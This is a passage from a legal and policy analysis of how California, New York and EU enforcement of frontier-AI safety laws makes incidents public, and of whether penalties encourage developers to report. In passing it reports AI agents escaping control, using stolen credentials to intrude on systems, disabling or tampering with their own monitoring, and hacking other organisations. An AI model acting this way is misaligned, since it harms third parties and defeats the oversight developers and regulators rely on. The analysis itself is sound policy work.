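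New York's Department of Financial Services often publishes much more. Its consent orders, which are settlements signed by the regulator and the company, usually describe the investigation in numbered paragraphs. In January 2023 the department settled with the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance. The order disclosed that by late 2021 Coinbase had a backlog of more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about possibly suspicious transactions, and it explained how the backlog grew. A frontier developer might report this kind of internal number only in confidence.

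The department reached that settlement under its powers over financial companies. The RAISE Act lets its new office penalize only failures to register or pay, so a consent order under the act alone would probably be about missing forms or payments. A settlement over unsafe testing or a company's breach of its framework would come from New York's Attorney General. Her office often settles through an "assurance of discontinuance", in which a company promises to stop a practice, and these documents commonly include the office's findings. She could therefore publish an account as full as the Coinbase order, but the RAISE Act does not require her to.

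In either state, the amount of detail made public is negotiable. A developer might pay more in return for a shorter account of what it did, and an Attorney General who wants money and quick changes might agree. The state is free to bargain for disclosure instead. Bonta could insist that OpenAI publish a list of the 80 incidents, with technical details removed where they would help attackers, or report regularly to the public on how its new controls were working.

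### The annual summaries

The states' annual summaries will reveal some information without a lawsuit. Starting in 2027, OES must produce an anonymized summary of incidents, leaving out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or that other laws bar it from releasing. SB 53 doesn't expressly require OES to post the summary online, but the summary goes to the Legislature and the Governor and is not exempt from disclosure, so anyone should be able to request a copy.

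The summary covers only events that meet SB 53's narrow definition. OES decided that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the threshold, so it shouldn't appear. If none of OpenAI's other incidents qualified, OES could accurately report no incidents from OpenAI, even though the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. Readers could easily mistake that report for evidence of safety.

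The summary also doesn't have to cover the internal-use filings. The hypothetical developer disclosed its three weeks without monitoring in one of those filings, and the lapse wasn't a critical safety incident because nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one. The annual report would omit it even if an OES analyst had read the filing and found it alarming.

Anonymity is also difficult in an industry with so few companies. If OES wrote that one developer's model had tampered with its own monitoring records, reporters would have only a handful of companies to consider, and one of them might already have published something similar. OES could avoid this by giving only a total or a few broad categories. That would satisfy the statute, but the public would learn very little. SB 53 doesn't require OES to include the number of late reports, the seriousness of each event or the state's response.

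From 2027, California's Attorney General must also publish an annual summary of the reports he receives from developers' employees. This summary could reveal more about dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone, because employees can report a serious danger that doesn't meet the definition of an incident. He too must protect trade secrets and public safety, as well as the employees' identities. Even a vague description may identify an employee who is one of three people working on a safety system, so the Attorney General may have to omit some of the most specific warnings.

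New York has no equivalent summary of employees' reports. The DFS office's first summary of incidents is due in 2028, a year after developers begin filing. The office will probably have more material than OES if it makes rules requiring fuller incident reports, but it will be dealing with the same small group of recognizable companies.

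## What EU proceedings make public

In an updated model report, the hypothetical developer also told the EU's AI Office about its three weeks without monitoring. The Commission could investigate the lapse, fine the developer and close the case, and the AI Act would not require it to tell the public. It would probably announce a fine anyway, as it does in other cases against technology companies. But it might not publish its full reasons for months, and the evidence could stay confidential for years.

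### What Article 78 keeps secret

*Article 78* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) imposes confidentiality on the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act, including the outside experts who test models. They must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, the conduct of investigations and proceedings, public and national security, and classified material.

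Article 78 adds to an older duty of professional secrecy in Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Officials, even after they leave their jobs, may not disclose information covered by this duty, particularly information about companies' business relations and costs.

Neither rule makes everything a company sends to the Commission secret. In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (2006), a case about a cartel of Austrian banks, the EU's lower court held that professional secrecy protects information only if few people know it, disclosing it could cause serious harm, and the interest in keeping it secret deserves protection. The court added that a company fined for a cartel has no special claim to keep the details of its offense from the public.

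On that reasoning, the developer could not keep the lack of monitoring secret once the Commission had found it illegal. Before then, the developer could invoke the presumption of innocence. A description of how its model breaks into networks would probably stay secret in either case, because publishing it would endanger public security.

Article 78 still lets authorities issue warnings, so if the model were breaking into hospital networks, the Commission could tell hospitals what to look for. Companies must also provide information when national criminal law requires it. The Commission can share confidential material with regulators outside the EU, but only under an arrangement that guarantees confidentiality, so a foreign agency couldn't simply publish it.

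Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive makes an exception to trade secret protection for people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest, or while exercising their freedom of expression. This exception would help a journalist or whistleblower more than a Commission official, whom the treaty still binds.

Authorities must also delete data once they no longer need it. A historian who asked for the developer's monitoring logs in 2040 might find that the Commission had deleted them.

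### Who sees the file during a case

The developer can ask to see the Commission's file once it receives the preliminary findings, but this access reveals nothing to the public. The developer already knows about its own lapse, so the file is useful to it for what others supplied, such as a complaint from a business customer or logs from a company that the model attacked.

Under Article 8 of the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, the developer must give the Commission the names of the outside lawyers, economists and technical experts who will read the unredacted documents. None may be employees of the developer. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it, they must tell the Commission and give assurances that they no longer have access. The Commission can require them to read the documents at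 its offices, and they may use what they read only for the case and related litigation.

These advisers have one week to ask for a version of a document that they can show their client. The Commission grants such requests only exceptionally, if the developer can't properly defend itself otherwise. No one gets access to the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities, although the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove the infringement.

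Under Article 9, the Commission can require a company to mark the passages it considers secret, justify each one, and provide a redacted version with a short description of every cut. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. A company would have to defend its redactions in much the same way in a California court.

The Commission can also disclose information over a company's objection, either because it isn't secret or because there is "an overriding interest in its disclosure". It must first tell the company, which has one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision setting a disclosure date at least a week after it notifies the company of the decision. The company could use that time to ask the EU courts to suspend the disclosure.

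The regulation doesn't define an overriding interest. Its recitals discuss weighing the harm of disclosure against the accused provider's right to be heard, so the drafters may have been thinking of the provider's defense rather than the public. But Article 9 lets the Commission ask companies to mark the secret parts of its decisions, which would make little sense if the Commission never meant to publish them.

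The developer could also object that Article 9 doesn't cover the model report. Article 9 forbids disclosing secrets in material that the Commission obtained "for the purposes of proceedings", but the report arrived before any proceedings opened. Article 78 would then apply, and it has no clause about an overriding interest.

### No duty to publish

The AI Act doesn't require the Commission to publish a fine. The European Commission's text of Article 101 requires it only to inform the AI Board "as appropriate". The Commission sends preliminary findings only to the provider, and Article 93, which covers withdrawals, has no publication clause. The implementing regulation doesn't add a publication requirement. Under the EU treaties, a decision addressed to a particular company takes effect when the Commission notifies that company, whether or not anyone else is told.

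The Commission still has wide discretion over what it makes public. In the Bank Austria case, the court treated the Commission as generally free to publish where no law requires or forbids it, subject to professional secrecy.

The Commission has much less discretion over publication in two neighboring fields. Article 30 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main competition enforcement law, and Article 80 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) both require it to publish its main decisions, including the parties' names, the main content and any penalty, while protecting confidential information.

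| Commission act | Competition law | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Must publish | Must publish | Must inform the AI Board as appropriate |
| Finding of a breach, or order to end it | Must publish | Must publish | No duty |
| Urgent interim order | Must publish | Must publish | No duty |
| Decision making a company's commitments binding | Must publish | Must publish | No duty |
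| Preliminary findings | No duty | No duty | No duty |

EU legislators wrote the AI Act two years after the DSA and gave the Commission similar powers to demand information and accept commitments, but they left out the DSA's publication duty. It is unclear whether they did so deliberately.

The omission matters most for commitments and least for a withdrawal, since customers would notice that the model was gone. If the hypothetical developer promised to monitor all internal use and the Commission made the promise binding, the Commission would have to publish that decision under the DSA. Under the AI Act, it could close the matter without anyone outside learning that the monitoring had ever been off.

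### What the public learned about X

The Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social media platform, €120 million on 5 December 2025. This was the first decision to find a breach of the DSA, according to PBS's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025). The case shows how the Commission releases information when the law requires it to publish.

| Date | Event | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
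| 18 December 2023 | Commission opens proceedings | An announcement of the suspected breaches |
| 12 July 2024 | Commission sends preliminary findings | A summary, but not the findings themselves |
| 5 December 2025 | Commission fines X | The amount, the grounds and the deadlines for X to respond |
| Late January 2026 | US House Judiciary Committee releases the decision | The unredacted text |
| 22 May 2026 | News service MLex reports that the Commission has published the decision | The Commission's public version |
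| 16 July 2026 | Commission accepts X's plan to comply | A press release describing the plan |

The announcement of the fine covered X's paid blue checkmarks, its archive of advertisements and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. X had 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would deal with the checkmarks and 90 to fix the other problems, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The announcement described the violations in general terms but included little of the evidence.

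The full decision was much more specific. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) gives several examples from it. X's reviewers spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds on each application for verified status. A report from the advertising archive took 3 minutes and 20 seconds to arrive, even if it was empty, because the tool made the user's browser check for updates exactly 100 times. By May 2024, X had rejected 95.8% of researchers' applications for data.

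The first page of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) is marked "SENSITIVE", with an instruction not to "read or carry openly in public places". The Republican-led House committee published it anyway. The official version came out almost four months later, about five and a half months after the fine, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). The DSA sets no deadline for publication.

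MLex counted 181 pages in the official version, and Fabbri had counted 183 in the leaked one, so the Commission probably blacked out particular details rather than whole chapters. Fabbri notes that the Commission has not published the records underlying its DSA investigations, including its requests for information. The decision often cites X's answers to those requests, so readers get the Commission's account of the answers without the documents.

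The December decision, which covered three questions, also left out whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks its platform creates. That question was part of the original case, and the Commission had opened an investigation into it under a separate case number. It is the closest DSA equivalent to asking whether an AI developer's safety work was good enough.

Fabbri argues that outside researchers could have reached most of the Commission's conclusions without confidential information. He suspects that the Commission's secrecy comes more from habits formed in competition law than from any real danger of exposing business secrets. His argument is convincing for X, whose checkmarks anyone can see, but it applies poorly to the hypothetical developer. Nobody outside the company could have seen that the monitoring was off, so the developer would probably ask the Commission to redact that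 fact from a decision.

### Asking for the documents

EU citizens and residents, and companies and organizations registered in the EU, can request Commission documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's freedom of information law. A newspaper based only in California has no such right. The Commission can refuse a request if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure.

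In principle, officials must read each document and release whatever they can, but for several kinds of investigation file the EU courts let them presume that disclosure would do harm. The Court of Justice accepted this presumption for state aid files in 2010, in *Commission v Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau*, and later for merger and cartel files. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* explains the courts' reasoning. The laws on these investigations give the companies involved, but not outsiders, a right to see the file, and letting any citizen get the same papers on request would defeat that restriction.

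The presumption saves officials from reading thousands of pages, but people requesting a document can only argue without seeing it that it falls outside the presumption or that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the reasons for secrecy. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, calls these presumptions "legally problematic" and describes how they leave large parts of the Commission's work outside public access.

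The European Commission's (2024) internal rules extend the presumption to files under the DSA "and comparable administrative procedures". The rules don't name the AI Act, which was already law, but the phrase seems broad enough to cover it. Some other entries on the rules' list apply only until nobody can contest the outcome of the proceedings in court. The entry for competition and DSA files has no such limit, so the presumption might last after a case is over.

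Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* reports that no court had approved a presumption for DSA files when the Commission wrote these rules. In March 2025 a group of campaigners and academics asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul parts of them (Access Info, *Joint legal challenge filed against European Commission's new access to documents rules*, 2025). That case and another by the environmental group ClientEarth were still pending in November 2025. A ruling against the Commission could open AI Act files as well.

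It can take more than a year for even a redacted report to become public. In September 2023, a journalist asked the Commission for the risk report that X had sent it 12 days earlier. The Commission refused in November and confirmed its refusal the following June, by which time the report was part of an investigation file. X published a redacted version in November 2024, as the DSA required. The journalist thought X had cut too much, and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to review the report and release as much as possible.

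The European Commission refused again, arguing that releasing such reports would bypass the DSA's own system, in which platforms redact and publish them. It also classed an interest in understanding a platform's risks as private, much like the interest of someone seeking documents for a lawsuit. It had not contested any of X's redactions.

That second argument is weak, because millions of people use the platform and the risks include harm to children and elections. The European Ombudsman rejected it and closed the case on 7 May 2026 with a finding of maladministration (*Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, 2026). She said the public needs timely information about risks partly because companies are developing new AI tools so quickly. But she can't order the Commission to release anything, so after more than two and a half years the journalist had only the version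 that X chose to publish.

Someone requesting the hypothetical developer's model report would have a harder case. The Ombudsman's main argument was that a platform can't expect complete secrecy for a report it must eventually publish. AI developers don't have to publish their full model reports, even if they signed the Code of Practice. The requester would have to rely on the public interest in knowing that a company had left a dangerous model unmonitored.

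If the Commission decided to release the report against the developer's wishes, it would have to notify the developer and wait ten working days, giving the developer time to go to court. Once released, the report would be available to everyone, and the Commission would have to publish it online.

### What an appeal exposes

An appeal to the EU courts makes some information public even if the Commission has published nothing. X.AI Holdings, one of the companies the Commission fined along with X's operator and Musk, sued in the General Court on 16 February 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union published a two-page notice of the case, *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), on 4 May, 18 days before MLex reported that the Commission's decision had been published.

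The notice names the parties and lists eight legal arguments. One is that the Commission relied on evidence it had not disclosed to the company and denied it full access to the file. The notice doesn't describe the evidence. It also lists arguments against holding a parent company liable for a platform run by its subsidiary. Whether a parent can be liable could also determine whose turnover sets the maximum fine for an AI developer.

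The written arguments are also withheld at first. In 2010, after an association of foreign journalists in Brussels asked for the Commission's court submissions, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could presume them confidential while a case was pending, but not after it ended. Hearings are normally open to the public. Judgments are also public and usually set out the facts in detail, although a party can ask the judges to omit confidential information.

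If the hypothetical developer appealed by arguing that three weeks without monitoring didn't break the law, the judges could hardly decide that without describing what happened. A developer that cared more about secrecy than money would therefore have a reason to pay the fine and not appeal.

Companies can also challenge publication in court. After fining members of a hydrogen peroxide cartel in 2006, the Commission published a redacted decision in 2007 and proposed a fuller version in 2011. One of the companies, Evonik Degussa, objected, and the Court of Justice didn't rule until 2017.

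### The accusation in Europe and in California

California's complaint against OpenAI made public the figure of more than 80 losses of control before the company had filed any defense. The Commission sends its preliminary findings, the closest European equivalent, only to the company. In X's case, an official text with the full reasoning became public about 22 months after the Commission announced its preliminary findings.

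When OpenAI and Anthropic answer the AI Office's questions about their incidents, their answers go into a file that the public can't normally see. If OpenAI gave the AI Office a full list of its incidents, Europeans wouldn't learn the total unless the Commission or OpenAI published it.

Once published, a Commission decision is more informative than a complaint. California's complaint contains one side's allegations, whereas the decision against X sets out the Commission's findings and answers the company's arguments in turn. There might never be an account that full if a California case settled or a Commission case ended in binding commitments. If California sued the hypothetical developer over the same three weeks, Europeans could learn about the lapse from a court file in San Francisco while the AI Office kept its own information about it confidential.

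## Whether enforcement makes developers report more or less

When OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion in July, it said its agents had used stolen credentials, Boone reports. In November, California's lawyers included access through stolen or falsified credentials among the fraudulent acts they accuse OpenAI of, according to Vinyas. OpenAI could hardly have hidden this incident, because Hugging Face already knew about it. But a developer with an incident that no outsider has noticed can see that a candid report may become evidence against it, and that a lawsuit may make public what it told an agency in confidence. Failing to file is also risky, because it is one of the few things the state laws punish.

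### The price of silence

Two legal economists, Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modeled this choice with environmental and safety rules in mind. In their model, someone who has broken a rule can confess and pay a fixed sum, or stay quiet and risk a larger penalty. A company that cares only about its average costs will confess if:

cost of reporting ≤ chance of detection × penalty for silence

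If the penalty for breaking a rule is $1 million and the chance of detection is 20%, a company that breaks it and stays silent expects to pay $200,000. An enforcer could charge $200,000 to any company that confesses and deter just as many violations, because the expected penalty would be the same. The enforcer would save the cost of finding companies that confess, and risk-averse companies would prefer the smaller, certain penalty. A lower charge would weaken deterrence. If it were only $50,000, a company that stood to gain $100,000 by breaking the rule would break it and confess.

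A developer that reports a critical safety incident on time under California's SB 53 may not have broken any rule, so it may owe no penalty and pay only for the staff and lawyers who prepare a short report. With a 20% chance of detection and the maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected penalty for not reporting is $200,000. Reporting almost certainly costs less than that, so on this arithmetic even California's small penalty is enough to make reporting worthwhile.

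The calculation changes if a report can also lead to bad publicity and a wider lawsuit, such as Attorney General Rob Bonta's unfair competition case. Suppose these would cost the developer $50 million. It could lose the same amount by staying silent, because officials who discover a hidden incident can sue over that too. The developer therefore has to judge whether reporting makes the loss more likely.

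The table assumes that the report costs $50,000 to prepare, officials have a 20% chance of detecting an unreported incident, the developer has €20 billion in turnover, and one euro equals one dollar. The EU column uses the maximum fine of 3% of turnover.

| Chance that a report leads to the $50 million loss | Average cost of reporting | Average cost of silence in California | Average cost of silence in the EU |
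|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.05 million | $10.2 million | $130 million |
| 20% | $10.05 million | $10.2 million | $130 million |
| 30% | $15.05 million | $10.2 million | $130 million |

In California, the developer is better off reporting in the first two rows and staying silent in the third. The SB 53 penalty adds $200,000 to the cost of silence, so it changes the decision only when the two risks are almost equal. Nearly all the cost of either choice comes from the lawsuit and the publicity.

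With a 3% fine, reporting is cheaper for the developer in every row, even if a report would make the $50 million loss certain. But 3% is the maximum, and the Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules. In the last row, reporting is cheaper only if the developer expects a fine of more than about €25 million, or 0.13% of its turnover.

### When the filing reveals a violation

The hypothetical developer that ran its model for three weeks without monitoring has a harder choice, because an honest summary would show that it broke its own framework. In California it could owe $1 million for that. If it left the lapse out and the Attorney General found it, it could owe $2 million, counting the misleading summary as a second violation. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty for leaving it out is $400,000. Leaving publicity aside, an honest summary therefore has a lower expected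 penalty only if the developer thinks there is less than a 40% chance that it will lead to a penalty.

The chance is probably well below 40%, since OES may have no authority to pass the summaries on. That makes candor safer for the developer but less useful to the state. In New York, the second violation could cost $3 million, which raises the threshold to 80%. But New York's office can send a summary to the Attorney General the day it arrives.

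In the EU, the provider could also be fined for the lapse itself, as a failure to reduce a systemic risk, under the same 3% ceiling that applies to hiding it. Hiding the lapse would cost this provider at most €120 million on average (20% of €600 million), so it would want some assurance that reporting it would cost less. Neither Article 101 of the AI Act nor the state laws guarantee a lower penalty for reporting, although a judge or the Commission could take it into account. Under EU competition law, by contrast, the first company to reveal a secret cartel can escape its fine entirely.

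The chance of detection also varies widely around the 20% figure. When an AI agent attacks another company, the victim may notice, so the chance can be close to 100%. But a lapse in internal monitoring leaves traces only on the developer's own servers. If the chance of detection is 2%, a $1 million penalty amounts to an expected penalty of $20,000 for not reporting, less than many companies would spend on legal advice about the filing. Raising that chance depends on employees who are willing to speak up and on officials with the time and skill to notice what a filing leaves out.

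Kaplow and Shavell's model also assumes that people know what they did, but developers may not know what their models did. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face. A developer that monitors its models poorly will have less to report, and a heavier penalty for not reporting could even make poor monitoring more attractive, unless the law punishes that too.

### Factories that turned themselves in

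The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its Audit Policy in 1995 to encourage companies to look for their own violations. The policy reduces or waives penalties for a company that finds a violation through its own checks, discloses it promptly and fixes it. It excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities used the policy between 1997 and 2003, according to *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008).

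Toffel and Short tested whether facilities that reported their own violations later polluted less. They matched disclosing facilities with others in the same industry that had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The sample had 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had disclosed a violation. They then compared how the two groups changed over up to five following years.

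Accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, fell by 20% at the disclosing facilities relative to the others, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. Regulators also inspected the disclosing facilities 17% less often, although the EPA had never promised this.

Both effects came from facilities with clean records. Among facilities with recent violations, releases fell by only 7%, too little to distinguish from chance, and the researchers found no drop in inspections, so regulators seem to have judged correctly which facilities to trust.

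The matching was careful, but the facilities still chose whether to disclose. A new, conscientious manager might have led a plant both to disclose a violation and to prevent spills. The facilities also reported their own toxic releases, so the data came from the companies whose honesty was in question.

The study also doesn't settle whether enforcement causes companies to disclose violations. Toffel and Short cite earlier research in which facilities were more likely to disclose after heavier scrutiny. But *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement led more companies to use the policy. It compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that had not used it but whose violations regulators had discovered. That comparison may understate the effect, because every company in the second group had already attracted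 a regulator's attention.

Companies mostly disclosed minor violations. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* describes an analysis of the policy's cases from 1994 to 1999, in which more than 90% of the disclosures were reporting and record-keeping violations. Some of the EPA staff Toffel and Short interviewed saw a disclosure as a red flag, so companies had reason to be careful about what they admitted.

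Little of this applies directly to AI. Environmental regulators could sort the facilities because they had years of inspection records, whereas no state official inspects AI developers. The EPA's program was voluntary and offered lower penalties in return for disclosure, while the AI filings are compulsory and bring no such reduction. There are also only a handful of AI companies, too few for the kind of averages that 688 disclosers allow. The finding about minor violations seems most likely to carry over, because admitting to a missing form does any company little harm.

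### Pilots and limited immunity

US aviation goes further than the EPA by sending the reports to NASA, which can't punish anyone. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975, and NASA took over collecting the reports the next year.

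Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report near misses and their own errors to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The FAA can't use the reports in enforcement cases unless they concern accidents or crimes.

If the FAA learns of a pilot's error from a source other than a report to NASA, it can still investigate and record a violation. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license if the error was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years.

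NASA has received roughly two million reports, which suggests that people in aviation trust the arrangement. It is unknown how many of them would have reported without the immunity. Toffel and Short quote a 2004 finding by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, that the FAA and NASA had "no formal national evaluation program" to measure the system's effectiveness.

The protection would be hard to copy for AI companies. Anonymity can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but it means little when there are only a few developers. The people who report to NASA are also mostly individuals worried about their licenses. The closer parallel to them in AI would be the engineer who switched off the monitoring, and SB 53 already protects some employees from retaliation.

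The FAA has a separate program for companies, under which it generally doesn't fine an airline that discloses a violation and corrects it. In 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on some of its planes, but an FAA supervisor let it keep flying them before they were inspected. The public learned about this in 2008, after FAA inspectors took their concerns to Congress, and Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million. If a regulator is lenient with companies that report problems, someone has to check that the companies have fixed them.

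### Whether the state penalties are trivial

Stanford Law School's essay on SB 53 warns that a $1 million penalty "may prove trivial" compared with the revenues and market values of the companies the law covers. The model supports this view for filings that could lead to a costly lawsuit, but not for routine reports that cost little to prepare.

The essay also objects that only the Attorney General can enforce the law, which makes one busy office a bottleneck. In the model, this has the same effect as a low penalty ceiling, because raising the chance of detection from 2% to 20% increases the expected penalty as much as raising the ceiling from $1 million to $10 million. Better detection seems the more useful reform, because it would also give officials information they lack.

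The evidence from developers' conduct is mixed. If the Midas Project is right about OpenAI's missing risk tiers, the penalty did not get the company to keep a promise that was fairly easy to keep, although OpenAI may have believed that its older framework was enough. Industry groups objected to a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error, which suggests that the sum matters to their members, although they may have been thinking of the smaller ones or of the precedent.

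### Reputation and the threat of stricter law

On another view, the size of the penalty matters less than what customers, investors and legislators do with the information. Markets punish companies that disclose bad news, according to this theory, and fear of reputational damage encourages compliance. The Stanford essay describes the theory skeptically, noting that financial disclosure rules did not prevent the 2008 crash.

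Reputation was already affecting companies unevenly before SB 53. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, noted that Anthropic was voluntarily publishing detailed documentation on its models and their risks. Critics meanwhile faulted xAI for opaque safety testing and a lack of public reporting after its chatbot Grok produced antisemitic content. Legal penalties matter most for companies that care less about their reputation for safety.

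SB 53's penalty doesn't easily explain OpenAI's behavior in 2026. The company published a long account of the Hugging Face intrusion, which OES had said it didn't have to report, then published six more incident reports. It also asked California to strengthen the law.

Fear of lawsuits and stricter laws is a plausible explanation for OpenAI's disclosure, since legislators and Bonta were looking into the intrusion by September. But OpenAI may also have wanted to warn other developers, or to influence the rules before someone else wrote them. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents, though neither faced a California lawsuit.

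The model also predicts that a company will publish the incidents outsiders are likely to discover and keep quiet about the rest. The alleged gap between OpenAI's 27 published incidents and the more than 80 it admitted to the state would fit that prediction, though the unpublished incidents may have been less serious.

### Whether publicity chills candor

Bonta's complaint gives developers a reason to publish less. It cites OpenAI's October report that its agents could disable monitoring, and a November research report in which, Boone writes, OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The November report is ordinary safety research that every developer could use. If it helps prove a case against the company that published it, lawyers at other companies may advise against publishing similar findings.

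A judge could reduce the chilling effect by giving OpenAI credit for its published reports. In early December the case was less than three weeks old, so it was too early to tell whether OpenAI or its rivals were publishing less.

Saying little may not keep a company out of court. The complaint that Platkin LLP filed against five developers for a group of nonprofits opens with four examples of what AI agents did without human control, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The news reports cited for these examples concern OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies are also defendants. If developers expect lawsuits whatever they publish, they have less to lose by being candid.

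Publishing detailed reports can also help attackers and rivals, but that is little reason to withhold the number of incidents or their dates. Some details are worth sharing with rivals, because a company that reads how another's agents escaped can check its own test environment for the same weakness. NASA publishes pilots' reports for this reason.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the California governor's working group on frontier AI, which cited the tobacco industry as an example of how companies "can distort public understanding despite available evidence." Confidential filings might protect officials from such distortion, but customers and voters would still depend on the companies' own accounts. Bonta makes a related accusation, that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency."

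Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. If lawsuits make developers write vaguer filings, the state will learn less. But developers could also file vague summaries if they expected no enforcement. The EPA's experience suggests that leniency mostly prompts reports of minor violations, so officials would still need to investigate, as Bonta did with OpenAI, to find the serious ones.
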